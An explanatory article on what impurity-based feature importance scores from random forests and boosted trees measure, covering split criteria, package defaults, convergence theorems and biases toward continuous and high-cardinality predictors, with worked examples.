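# What feature importance scores from tree ensembles show about the predictors

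## How does a tree ensemble arrive at an importance score?

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees to predict an outcome, written Y, from a set of predictors, which machine-learning texts call features. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two main kinds. Epidemiologists use them to predict disease from test results, and actuaries use them to predict claims from a firm's characteristics. Tree ensembles are attractive because the fitting procedure searches for thresholds and combinations of predictors, so the analyst does not have to specify them in advance.

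A model of several hundred trees is too large for anyone to read, so software packages give each predictor an importance score, and analysts rank the predictors by it. Very often this is the impurity score, which adds up how much purer the groups of observations become each time a tree splits them on that predictor.

### How one tree chooses its splits

A decision tree sorts observations into groups by a sequence of tests, such as "is cholesterol above this threshold?". In *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) fit a small tree to the records of 270 patients to predict who has heart disease. Its three tests, or splits, use two predictors, serum cholesterol and ST depression (a measurement from an electrocardiogram), and divide the patients into four final groups, or leaves. All patients in a leaf receive the same prediction, which is the majority class or,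 where the outcome is a number, the mean.

The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all observations in one node. It tries every threshold on every predictor, keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups least mixed, and repeats the search inside each group. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each node and never revisits an earlier one, even if a worse first split would have led to a better tree.

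Impurity measures how mixed the outcome values in a node are. For a numerical outcome, it is the variance. For classes, the two common measures are the Gini index, 1 − Σp<sub>k</sub>², and the entropy, −Σp<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of class k in the node. If half the patients in a node are ill, the Gini index is 0.5 and the entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is 1. If all or none are ill, both are 0.

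A split at node t sends N<sub>L</sub> of its N<sub>t</sub> observations to the left and N<sub>R</sub> to the right. The fall in impurity i is

$$\Delta i(t) = i(t) - \frac{N_L}{N_t}\, i(t_L) - \frac{N_R}{N_t}\, i(t_R)$$

Suppose a node holds 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and a threshold splits them into a left group of 60 (45 ill) and a right group of 40 (5 ill). The Gini index is 0.5 before the split, 0.375 in the left group and about 0.219 in the right. Weighted by size, the two groups average 0.3125, so the split lowers impurity by 0.1875. CART computes this decrease for every possible split and chooses the split with the largest one. When variance is the impurity measure, as Wright and colleagues point out, the split that lowers impurity most is the one that leaves the smallest squared error.

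The algorithm stops when it reaches a limit the analyst set, such as a maximum depth or a minimum group size. Without a limit, it continues until each leaf is pure or holds a single observation, which gives a fully grown tree.

### How forests and boosting combine trees

Single trees predict rather poorly because they are unstable. A slight change to one observation can alter the entire structure of a tree (Scornet, 2020, *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*). Averaging many trees reduces this instability, but the trees have to differ, and an analyst usually has only one data set to grow them from.

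Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) avoids this problem by resampling. For each tree, the software draws n observations at random, with replacement, from the n available. Each sample includes about two thirds of the observations. The software grows the tree without the remaining third, called the out-of-bag observations, and can later use them to test the tree.

Resampling alone leaves the trees fairly similar. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

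$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. One strong predictor is enough to keep ρ high, because almost every tree splits on it near the top. A random forest lowers ρ by drawing a few predictors at random at each node and choosing the best split among only those. Wright and colleagues say it is typical to draw a third of the predictors, or the square root of their number.

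Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another. With squared error as the loss, the algorithm fits a first tree, usually a shallow one, and computes the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted outcomes. It fits the next tree to those residuals, adds a fraction of that tree's prediction (the learning rate) to the running total, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The finished model, like a forest, combines the predictions of many trees, and the XGBoost tutorial *Introduction to Boosted Trees* treats the two as the same kind of model trained differently. The training matters for importance because a split in a late boosted tree reduces the variance of a residual rather than of Y itself.

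### The impurity score

The score for a forest follows from the falls in impurity. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\text{Imp}(X_j) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{T} \; \sum_{t \in T,\; t \text{ splits on } X_j} \frac{N_t}{N}\, \Delta i(t)$$

M is the number of trees, N the number of observations used to grow each tree, and N<sub>t</sub> the number that reach node t. Each split on predictor X<sub>j</sub> contributes its fall in impurity multiplied by the share of observations that reach it. The score is the sum of these products within each tree, averaged over the trees. It is also called mean decrease in impurity and, when the Gini index measures impurity, Gini importance.

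The weight N<sub>t</sub>/N gives splits near the top of a tree most of the influence. If the 100 patients above come from a tree grown on 400, their split adds 0.25 × 0.1875, about 0.047, to its predictor's total. A split of four patients far down the same tree can add at most 0.005. But a fully grown tree has many such splits, and their small contributions add up.

Most packages then normalise the scores, dividing each by their sum so that they total one. In scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, a random forest normalises the scores within each tree before averaging them across trees. Some packages instead set the top score to 100 and scale the rest in proportion.

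For example, let A and B be independent predictors that each take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and let Y = 3A + B. Y is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 3 or 4, with mean 2 and variance 2.5.

CART splits on A first. The values are 0 and 1 where A = 0, and 3 and 4 where A = 1, so the variance within each group is 0.25. This split reduces the variance from 2.5 to 0.25, a reduction of 2.25. CART then splits each group on B, which reduces the group's variance from 0.25 to zero. Each of these two splits involves half the observations, so B's total is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25.

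Now suppose that B is the only candidate at the top node, as can happen in a forest. Splitting on B gives the groups {0, 3} and {1, 4}, each with variance 2.25, so this split removes 0.25, and the two splits on A below it together remove 2.25. The totals are the same in either order, but this no longer holds when predictors are correlated or interact. The normalised scores are 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B.

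In this example, A and B have effects of 3 and 1 on Y, but their importance scores are 0.90 and 0.10. The ratio is 9 to 1 rather than 3 to 1 because the impurity score is based on variance, which averages squared deviations. Reading the scores as effect sizes would therefore overstate A's effect relative to B's. Taking their square roots would recover the correct ratio here, but only because A and B have the same spread.

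Normalisation also removes information about how much of the variance in Y the model explains. Suppose Y gains a random disturbance with variance 22.5 that no predictor explains, and the three splits stay the same. With unlimited data, A still removes 2.25 of the variance and B still removes 0.25, so the normalised scores remain 0.90 and 0.10. But the variance of Y is now 25, so the model explains a tenth of it instead of all of it.

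### Gain and split counts in boosted trees

Boosting libraries compute a close relative of the impurity fall and call it gain. For each observation XGBoost takes the first derivative g of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and the second derivative h. Let G and H be the sums of g and h over the observations in a group. The score of a group is S = G²/(H + λ), and the gain of a split, which AMD's *Exploring XGBoost*, a technical article from the chip maker, derives step by step, is

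$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{parent}}\right] - \gamma$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the scores of the new left and right leaves, and the third is the score of the leaf that the split would replace. The parameters λ and γ set regularisation penalties, which keep the model simple. The λ penalty shrinks the leaf predictions, and γ is a fixed penalty for the additional leaf.

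With squared error and no regularisation, this expression is the fall in impurity in another guise. Take the loss as ½(y − p)², where p is the current prediction, and write r for the residual y − p. The first derivative is then −r and the second is 1, so G² becomes (Σr)² and H becomes the number of observations. Setting λ and γ to zero leaves

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\sum_L r)^2}{N_L} + \frac{(\sum_R r)^2}{N_R} - \frac{(\sum r)^2}{N_t}\right]$$

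The sum of squared errors around the mean of any group is Σr² − (Σr)²/N, where N is the size of the group. Subtracting the two children's sums of squared errors from the parent's cancels the Σr² terms, because the children together contain the same observations as the parent, and leaves the bracket in the gain formula. Gain is therefore half the fall in the sum of squared errors. Dividing that fall by the number of observations in the tree gives the weighted fall in variance used in the impurity score, so total gain and the impurity score give each predictor the same share of the credit within a tree. For other losses, such as the logistic loss for yes-or-no outcomes, gain approximates the fall in that loss and matches neither the Gini index nor entropy.

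Libraries also offer a cruder measure, the number of splits that use a predictor. Google's *Variable importances*, part of a course on decision forests, justifies this measure on the grounds that the learning algorithm would not have used a predictor in many conditions if the predictor did not matter. But a single tree for Y = 3A + B splits once on A and twice on B, because each branch created by the split on A needs its own split on B. By split count, B is therefore twice as important as A, even though A has the larger coefficient.

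The split count also changes with settings unrelated to the data, such as tree depth. After 100 rounds of boosting on this example with a learning rate of 0.1, two-level trees give A 100 splits and B 200. Single-split trees give A 55 and B 45, because the algorithm splits on A for the first 11 rounds, until A's remaining effect is smaller than B's, and then alternates between them. A's total gain is nine times B's in both models.

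### What the packages report by default

Depending on the software, the default "feature importance" can be any of these quantities. The table shows the default scores from four packages for a single two-level tree for Y = 3A + B, grown on 100 observations without resampling or regularisation.

| Software and function | What it returns by default | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn random forest, `feature_importances_` | impurity score, normalised to sum to one | 0.90 | 0.10 |
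| R's randomForest, `importance()` | total fall in the sum of squared errors, not normalised | 225 | 25 |
| XGBoost in Python, `feature_importances_` | average gain per split, normalised to sum to one | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| XGBoost in Python, `get_score()` | number of splits | 1 | 2 |
| XGBoost in R, `xgb.importance()` | share of total gain | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| LightGBM, `feature_importance()` | number of splits | 1 | 2 |

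XGBoost appears three times, with different scores, because its `get_score` function offers several measures. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, the default, "weight", counts a predictor's splits, while "gain" is the average gain over those splits and "total_gain" is the sum. The average favours a predictor that appears rarely but high in the tree, which is why A scores 0.95. LightGBM, another popular boosting library, counts splits unless the user asks for gain.

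R's randomForest package returns the impurity score from any fit. It returns the permutation score, which is the rise in prediction error after shuffling one predictor's values, only if the user requests it. The package scales this score, and Scornet notes that the scaled score depends on the number of trees.

Default settings for the forests also differ. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* by default considers all the predictors at each split, which amounts to plain bagging, and grows trees fully. Scornet gives the customary default for regression as a third of the predictors. The two defaults produce different trees, so correlated predictors can receive different scores from the same data.

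### From a fitted model to a claim about the world

In their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone set out CART, which chooses splits by how much they reduce impurity. Breiman introduced random forests in 2001. Scornet traces the permutation score to that paper and the forest version of the impurity score to Breiman's 2002 work. Friedman introduced gradient boosting in *Greedy Function Approximation*, also published in 2001. In it, he averaged a tree-based importance measure over the boosted sequence of trees. Theory came much later than use. In 2013 Louppe and colleagues knew of only one earlier theoretical study of importance scores from trees, by Ishwaran in 2007, and in 2020 Scornet still wrote of the impurity score that "we do not even know what this indicator estimates".

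Analysts had meanwhile come to interpret the score as showing which variables "drive the phenomenon". *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) uses that phrase to describe the purpose of interpreting such models, though this doctoral thesis later documents several defects of the score. The phenomenon is something in the world, such as a disease or a market, but the formula uses only the nodes, counts and impurities of a model fitted to one sample.

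A single paper can treat importance scores both as descriptions of a model and as evidence of causes. In *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors*, Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) trained forests and boosted trees on more than 500 characteristics of firms to predict cyber incidents. They used impurity, permutation and SHAP scores (SHAP divides each prediction among the predictors) to pick out the 20 most influential characteristics, and presented the leading ones as potential risk factors for insurers. They warn that importance scores reflect the mechanics of the model and do not imply causal relationships, but earlier in the paper they write that certain measures of a firm's customer reviews "significantly affect the cyber risk of a firm". A firm might act on that claim by improving its reviews to prevent data breaches, but the impurity formula does not measure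 whether this would work.

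## When does the score measure a predictor's contribution correctly?

The impurity score is computed from a fitted model, but theorists have worked out what it converges to for some kinds of data and trees, with favourable results. In any single tree, the scores add up to the variance that the tree explains, but dividing that total correctly among the predictors takes further conditions. Scornet proved that the division is correct when the outcome is a sum of separate effects of independent predictors. Louppe and colleagues proved a different result that allows for correlated predictors and interactions but applies to trees that pick their predictors at random.

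### The scores of a tree add up to its R-squared

Let u<sub>s</sub> be the average variance of Y within a tree's leaves after s splits, with each leaf weighted by its share of the observations. Before the first split, the whole sample is one leaf, so u<sub>0</sub> is the variance of Y. Each leaf predicts its own mean, so after all S splits, u<sub>S</sub> is the tree's mean squared error on the observations used to grow it.

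A split at node t removes the term (N<sub>t</sub>/N) i(t) from this average and puts the terms of the two children in its place. It therefore lowers u by (N<sub>t</sub>/N) Δi(t), which is exactly the amount that the score formula credits to the predictor used in the split. Adding up the credit from all the splits gives

$$\sum_j \text{Imp}(X_j) = (u_0 - u_1) + (u_1 - u_2) + \dots + (u_{S-1} - u_S) = u_0 - u_S$$

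Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Dividing by the variance of Y leaves 1 − u<sub>S</sub>/u<sub>0</sub>, which is the tree's R-squared, the share of the variance it explains. Scornet proves the identity by the same cancellation, one level of the tree at a time.

In the earlier example, Y = 3A + B, the three splits reduce u from 2.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, then to zero, so the scores add up to 2.5 and R-squared is 1. The added disturbance raises every value of u by 22.5, which leaves the scores unchanged but lowers R-squared to 0.1.

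The identity holds for any data, even when predictors are correlated or interact, or when the tree has chosen its splits badly. For a forest, the scores sum to the average variance explained by the individual trees, each measured on its own bootstrap sample, rather than the variance explained by the forest's combined prediction.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) show in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that a similar identity holds for each predictor separately. They turn each split into a column of numbers, with one positive value for the observations sent left, one negative value for those sent right, and zero for those that never reach the node. A least-squares regression of Y on all these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly. The columns are uncorrelated with each other, so each adds a separate amount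 to R-squared. A regression on only the columns for one predictor's splits has an R-squared equal to that predictor's score divided by the variance of Y.

For Y = 3A + B without the disturbance, a model that uses only the column for A predicts 0.5 or 3.5 and has an R-squared of 0.9. A model that uses only the two columns for B predicts 1.5 or 2.5 and has an R-squared of 0.1.

This gives the score a precise meaning, but only as a measure of how well the tree fits its training data. The R-squared is computed on the same outcomes that the tree used to choose its splits, which Agarwal and colleagues call data snooping. If no two observations share the same predictor values, a fully grown regression tree makes no errors on its training data, so its R-squared is 1 even if most of the variance is noise.

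### Independent predictors with separate effects

To ask whether a tree divides the total correctly, one needs to know what the correct division is. There is an uncontroversial answer when the model is additive,

$$Y = m_1(X_1) + m_2(X_2) + \dots + m_d(X_d) + \varepsilon$$

and the predictors are independent. Each function m<sub>j</sub> can have any continuous shape, but the effect of one predictor never depends on the value of another. The variance of the predictable part of Y is then the sum of the variances of the components m<sub>j</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>), so each predictor has a contribution that stays the same whichever other predictors are in the model.

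Scornet proved that the impurity score converges to this contribution when the predictors are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian. For any margin of error, there is a depth beyond which every score falls within that margin with high probability, provided the data set is large enough. The depth is chosen first and stays fixed as the data grow, so each leaf ends up with many observations and the noise averages out within it.

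The theorem holds because a split on X<sub>1</sub> does not change the distribution of an independent X<sub>2</sub>. The variance of m<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) is the same in both child nodes as in the parent, so splits on X<sub>1</sub> can remove only the variance of X<sub>1</sub>'s own component. Once the tree is deep enough to remove nearly all the predictable variance, each predictor must have been credited with nearly all the variance of its own component. The order of the splits does not matter, and every sufficiently deep tree gives the same scores in the limit. A forest helps only by making the estimates less variable.

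In the linear case, where m<sub>j</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) = α<sub>j</sub>X<sub>j</sub>, the calculation can be done by hand. The variance of a uniform predictor between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so the score should converge to α<sub>j</sub>²/12. Scornet shows that with unlimited data the best split on a predictor is at the middle of the node's range, and that it lowers the variance by α<sub>j</sub>²w²/16, where w is the width of that range. The first split on X<sub>j</sub> therefore contributes α<sub>j</sub>²/16. Splitting both halves again contributes a quarter as much, the next round a quarter of that, and so on:

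$$\frac{\alpha_j^2}{16}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) = \frac{\alpha_j^2}{16}\cdot\frac{4}{3} = \frac{\alpha_j^2}{12}$$

An example is the model Y = 5X<sub>1</sub> + 3X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>3</sub> + ε. At each node the tree picks the predictor with the largest α<sub>j</sub>²w², so we can follow the tree level by level. The table gives the population values (the scores with unlimited data) for a tree of unlimited depth and for trees cut off at five and ten levels.

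| Predictor | Coefficient | Score, unlimited depth | Share of the total | Score, 5 levels | Score, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> | 5 | 2.083 | 71.4% | 2.051 | 2.075 |
| X<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 0.750 | 25.7% | 0.703 | 0.747 |
| X<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 0.083 | 2.9% | 0 | 0.078 |

The ranking is right, and multiplying a score by 12 and taking the square root gives the size of the coefficient, though not its sign. But the five-level tree gives X<sub>3</sub> a score of zero, because the first split on X<sub>3</sub> would come at the sixth level, after three rounds of splits on X<sub>1</sub> and two on X<sub>2</sub>. A score of zero from a shallow tree may therefore mean only that splits on stronger predictors were still more useful when the tree stopped growing. Ten levels are enough for all three predictors, but a ten-level tree has 1,024 leaves, and each needs many observations.

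Unlike regression coefficients, the scores do not depend on the units or scale of a predictor. Replacing income by its logarithm keeps the observations in the same order, so the tree can make the same splits. Scornet notes that the limiting score therefore stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, assuming that the theorem extends beyond uniform predictors.

Part of the result still holds when some predictors interact. Suppose the predictors fall into two groups that are independent of each other, and Y is a sum of one function of each group. Within a group, predictors may be correlated or interact in any way that the trees can learn. Scornet proves that the scores in each group then add up to the variance of that group's function. But he also gives examples in which equally good trees divide a group's total very differently among its predictors.

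The theorem is about limits and gives no sample size at which the scores become accurate. Scornet thought a rate of convergence would be difficult to derive. Convergence is probably slow in the setting where the theorem applies, because trees approximate smooth curves with steps and, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, are statistically inefficient at learning additive models.

### What random splitting measures

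Louppe and colleagues avoid the assumptions of additivity and independence by using totally randomised trees, in which the predictor for each node is drawn at random from those not yet used higher up the branch, regardless of which would lower impurity most. The predictors and the outcome are categorical, each split makes one branch for every value of the predictor, and the tree stops growing once every branch has used every predictor.

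With entropy as the impurity measure, the population value of the score has a neat form in terms of information. Write H(Y) for the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) for the entropy that remains, on average, once the value of X is known. The difference, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the mutual information between X and Y: how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Conditional mutual information does the same calculation for someone who already knows a set B of other predictors:

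$$I(X; Y \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, X)$$

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X has nothing to add about Y once B is known.

With two predictors, half of the trees start with X<sub>1</sub> and half with X<sub>2</sub>. In a tree that starts with X<sub>1</sub>, the fall in entropy at the top node is I(X<sub>1</sub>; Y). In a tree that starts with X<sub>2</sub>, the splits on X<sub>1</sub> come second, and their weighted falls add up to I(X<sub>1</sub>; Y | X<sub>2</sub>). The average over many trees is

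$$\text{Imp}(X_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(X_1; Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(X_1; Y \mid X_2)$$

Suppose X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent coin tosses, and Y is 1 if both come up heads and 0 otherwise. The entropy of Y is 0.811 bits. Knowing X<sub>1</sub> lowers this entropy to 0.5 bits on average, so I(X<sub>1</sub>; Y) is 0.311. If X<sub>2</sub> is already known, X<sub>1</sub> removes the remaining 0.5 bits. The score of X<sub>1</sub> is the average of 0.311 and 0.5, about 0.406. By symmetry X<sub>2</sub> has the same score, and the two scores add up to 0.811, the entropy of Y.

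For p predictors the formula averages over every set of predictors that could come before X<sub>m</sub> in a branch:

$$\text{Imp}(X_m) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)} \sum_{|B|=k} I(X_m; Y \mid B)$$

The inner sum runs over all sets B of k predictors that leave out X<sub>m</sub>. The weights arise because, in a totally randomised tree, X<sub>m</sub> is equally likely to come first, second or in any other position along a branch. Each position therefore has weight 1/p, shared equally among the possible sets of predecessors. With three predictors, the score of X<sub>1</sub> is one third of its information alone, one sixth of its information given X<sub>2</sub>, one sixth given X<sub>3</sub>, and one third given both. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) recognised this average as a Shapley value, a rule from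 game theory for sharing credit.

The scores of all the predictors add up to I(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>p</sub>; Y), the total information that they carry about the outcome, which is the counterpart of the R-squared identity. Louppe and colleagues checked the formula on a seven-segment display, like those on digital clocks, that shows each digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The outcome is the digit, and the predictors record which segments are lit. The total is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits, because the lit segments determine the digit. The lower left segment, which is lit for 0, 2, 6 and 8, has the highest score, 0.656. The lower right segment, which is dark only for 2, scores 0.225. A forest of 10,000 totally randomised trees reproduced all seven theoretical scores to within 0.004.

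The formula also holds for the Gini index and for variance if the decrease in those measures replaces mutual information. For Y = 3A + B, the order of the splits does not matter, so the two halves of A's score are equal. The same is true in Scornet's additive model, so averaging over orders is unnecessary there.

### A score of zero means irrelevance

Louppe and colleagues call a predictor irrelevant if I(X; Y | B) is zero for every set B of other predictors, including the empty set. They prove that, in totally randomised trees with unlimited data, the score is zero if and only if the predictor is irrelevant. The score is a weighted sum of the I(X; Y | B) values, which are never negative, and the weights are all positive, so the sum is zero only if every value is zero.

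Adding irrelevant predictors to the data also leaves the other scores unchanged. Sutera's doctoral thesis, *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2019), explains why. A split on an irrelevant predictor sends the same mix of outcomes to each branch, so a relevant predictor receives its credit in pieces lower in the tree, and these add up to the original amount.

This is a strict notion of irrelevance, so a positive score is weak evidence. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several ways a predictor can be irrelevant, two of which bear directly on the formula. A predictor is marginally irrelevant if it carries no information about Y on its own, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds none once all the other predictors are known.

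In a totally randomised forest, the size of a predictor's score does not show whether the predictor matters alone, in combination, or only as a substitute for another. For example, if two thermometers always agree, each is conditionally irrelevant for predicting ice on a road, because it adds nothing once the other is known. Both still score above zero, since each carries information alone. If Y is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise, each toss is marginally irrelevant, meaning that it carries no information about Y alone. But the two together determine Y, and each scores half a bit.

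### Which assumptions ordinary software and data break

The two theorems rest on different assumptions, and neither set describes a typical analysis.

| Assumption | Scornet's additive theorem | Louppe and colleagues' theorems | Ordinary software and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent predictors | needed | not needed | predictors in most data sets are correlated |
| No interactions | needed | not needed | unknown in advance, and often the reason for using trees |
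| Limited depth | needed | not needed; every branch uses every predictor | scikit-learn's forests grow their trees fully by default |
| Unlimited data | needed | needed | never true |
| Random choice of split variable | not needed | needed | the software takes the best of the candidates |
| Type of predictor | continuous, uniform | categorical, one branch per value | mixed types, two branches per split |

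The analyst can change the depth of the trees and how they choose split variables. Scornet strongly advises against computing impurity scores from fully grown trees, because noise in the outcome then enters the scores. Limiting the depth or setting a large minimum leaf size removes much of this noise but can give weak predictors a score of zero, as in the five-level tree above.

If each split considers only one candidate predictor, the choice of variable is random. But with 20 yes-or-no predictors, a tree that uses all of them in every branch has more than a million leaves, which few data sets could fill. Louppe and colleagues accept that with limited data it is sensible to let the tree pick promising predictors, even though the scores may be biased.

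That choice distorts the scores in the display example, where the data are in effect unlimited. When each split uses the best of all seven segments, the lower left segment's score rises from 0.658 to 0.835, and the lower right's falls from 0.221 to 0.120. The top segment, which ranked above the bottom one under random choice, now ranks below it. The total stays at 3.32 bits, so only its division among the segments has changed.

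Part of the irrelevance theorem still holds when each split considers more than one candidate. With unlimited data, an irrelevant predictor still scores zero, but Sutera and colleagues note that a zero no longer proves irrelevance, because a slightly better predictor can keep a relevant one from ever being chosen. A predictor that adds information beyond all the others combined always has a positive score, though it can still rank below one that adds nothing beyond the others, such as a noisy copy of the outcome.

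Binary splits are a smaller problem. Sutera's thesis extends the irrelevance theorem to trees with two branches per node that choose both the predictor and the split at random. But binary splits do change the sizes of the scores. In one example, a three-valued and a two-valued predictor each determine the outcome completely. With one branch per value, both score 0.459. With binary splits, the three-valued predictor scores 0.375 and the two-valued one 0.541, because a single random threshold on the three-valued predictor may fail to separate the outcomes.

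Neither theorem covers boosted trees. If boosting uses squared error and no regularisation, the R-squared identity still holds for each tree separately, with the current residuals in place of Y.

### How far recent theory relaxes the assumptions

*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) allows fully grown trees and mixed types of predictor while keeping most of the other assumptions. In its model, Y is the sum of an effect of one continuous predictor, an effect of one binary predictor, and noise, all independent. If the binary predictor's effect is strong enough for the tree to split on it first, its score converges to the correct value, the variance of its effect. The continuous predictor's score converges to the variance of its own effect plus the variance of the noise. In this case, full growth inflates only the continuous predictor's score, so comparing the two scores is misleading.

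Additivity is also not necessary for a tree to learn the relationship between the predictors and Y. *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) discusses an alternative, the sufficient impurity decrease condition, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2022. It requires that in every region of the data, some single split removes at least a fixed fraction of the predictable variance left there. Repeated splitting then shrinks the error towards zero, even if predictors interact.

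The condition excludes pure interactions, in which a predictor has no effect until another is known. The coin example is one, and so is the term (X<sub>1</sub> − 0.5)(X<sub>2</sub> − 0.5) with independent uniform predictors. The term averages zero on both sides of a first split on either predictor, wherever the split is made. According to *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024), the standard algorithm will rarely choose such predictors while others are available. Their scores can therefore be close to zero even though they affect the outcome, which cannot happen in totally randomised trees with unlimited data.

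The weaker condition, that trees learn the relationship, guarantees less than additivity does. When it holds, Scornet's more general results imply that the scores add up to the predictable variance of Y, but they do not determine how much of that variance each predictor receives.

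## Why can an irrelevant predictor score high?

In the totally randomised trees that Louppe and colleagues studied, a predictor that carries no information about the outcome scores zero if the data are unlimited. In a real sample it almost always scores above zero, and it can outrank predictors that matter. The software computes the score on the same observations it used to choose the splits, so splits that fit chance patterns raise the score. Most of this increase goes to predictors with many possible cut points, because they offer more ways to fit a chance pattern. Statisticians have proposed several corrections that separate relevant from irrelevant predictors better in simulations but do not solve the whole problem.

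### How noise turns into credit

A split never increases the average variance in the data used to grow the tree, because each new group gets its own mean. Splits on an irrelevant predictor can therefore raise its score but never lower it.

Suppose Y is pure noise with variance σ², and a tree splits a node of N<sub>t</sub> observations at an arbitrary point. The means of the two groups still differ a little by chance, which lowers the variance by σ²/N<sub>t</sub> on average. Multiplying by the node's share of the data, N<sub>t</sub>/N, gives σ²/N, whatever the size of the node. A fully grown tree needs N − 1 splits to separate N observations, so these reductions add up to (N − 1)σ²/N, nearly all the variance of the noise. CART chooses the best split instead of an arbitrary one, which shifts more of the reduction towards the top of the tree but leaves the total unchanged.

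When some predictors do carry information, the scores of a fully grown tree add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise. In the earlier example, Y is 3A + B plus noise with variance 22.5. With only A and B in the data, the tree has to stop after three splits, because all observations in a leaf then have the same values of A and B. If we add a continuous predictor C that is unrelated to Y, the tree in a very large sample still splits on A and B first, but then keeps splitting on C until no variance is left. The scores approach 2.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 22.5 for C. After normalisation these are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, so the irrelevant predictor C scores ten times as high as A, the most important one.

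### More cut points, more chances

At each node the software tries every cut point of every candidate predictor and keeps the best. An irrelevant predictor can produce a good split only by chance, and that chance rises with the number of cut points tried. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare this to running many statistical tests and reporting only the best one.

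A tree can try far more splits on some predictors than on others. In a node of 120 observations, a continuous predictor has up to 119 cut points, and a yes-or-no predictor has one. For a predictor with k unordered categories, the original algorithm can send any subset of them to the left, giving 2<sup>k−1</sup> − 1 possible splits. That is 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and 524,287 for twenty.

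*Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2019) traces the first warning about this bias to the 1984 CART book, but a simulation by Strobl and colleagues first clearly showed its effect on importance scores in forests. They generated 120 observations of a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors, one continuous and four categorical with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the predictors was related to the outcome, so all five should have had the same average score over the 1,000 runs. Instead, the continuous predictor and those with many categories scored far higher than the rest.

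Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category predictor informative, so that the probability of a positive outcome was 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. Its average score rose only slightly, and it did not stand out in the ranking. A larger sample does not solve this problem. Zhou and Hooker used the same five kinds of predictor with 1,000 observations, a numerical outcome and trees limited to five levels. The binary predictor ranked first only once its coefficient reached about 0.6, when it explained about 8% of the outcome's variance.

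Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, fitted a forest to Titanic passenger records to predict who survived, using age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID number. The ID ranked third of the four by impurity score, ahead of one genuine predictor. Randomly shuffling the IDs did not change this ranking, so the ID's score cannot reflect information hidden in the numbering.

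In a blog version of the analysis, HWR Berlin's *Variable Importance in Random Forests*, the ID even ranked second. One tree used it at the second level to split the third-class passengers, separating five of them from the other 491. This lowered the Gini index from 0.369 to 0.366, whereas a split on sex would have lowered it to 0.317. The random choice of candidates can explain this split, which the post calls hard to believe. The forest drew two predictors at each node, and ticket class cannot split passengers who all travelled third class. If the draw produced class and ID, the tree had to use the ID.

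### Why the noise goes to the continuous predictor

Simulations had long suggested that trees favor continuous predictors over categorical ones, and Li and Melikechi proved it in 2026. They first consider data in which no predictor is related to Y. As the sample size n grows, the variance reduction from the best split on a categorical predictor shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The reduction from a continuous predictor shrinks more slowly, because the number of cut points grows with the sample. The probability that a tree makes its first split on a continuous predictor therefore tends to one.

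The same holds throughout a tree of limited depth if every split node contains at least a fixed share of the data. In the limit, the continuous predictors receive all of the normalised importance and the categorical ones receive none. Limiting the depth makes the raw scores small, but normalisation scales them up to total one, so the output looks as informative as any other.

The bias is just as clear when both predictors affect the response. Let Y = X + Z + ε, where X is a standard normal predictor, Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε is standard normal noise. All three are independent and have variance one, so X and Z contribute equally to the variance of Y. But in fully grown trees, the normalised scores converge to 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Z.

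The tree's first split is on Z and removes 1 of the total variance of 3. Z is then constant within each of the two groups, so the tree cannot use it again. Only splits on X can remove the remaining variance of 2, half of which is noise, and all of it counts toward X's importance score.

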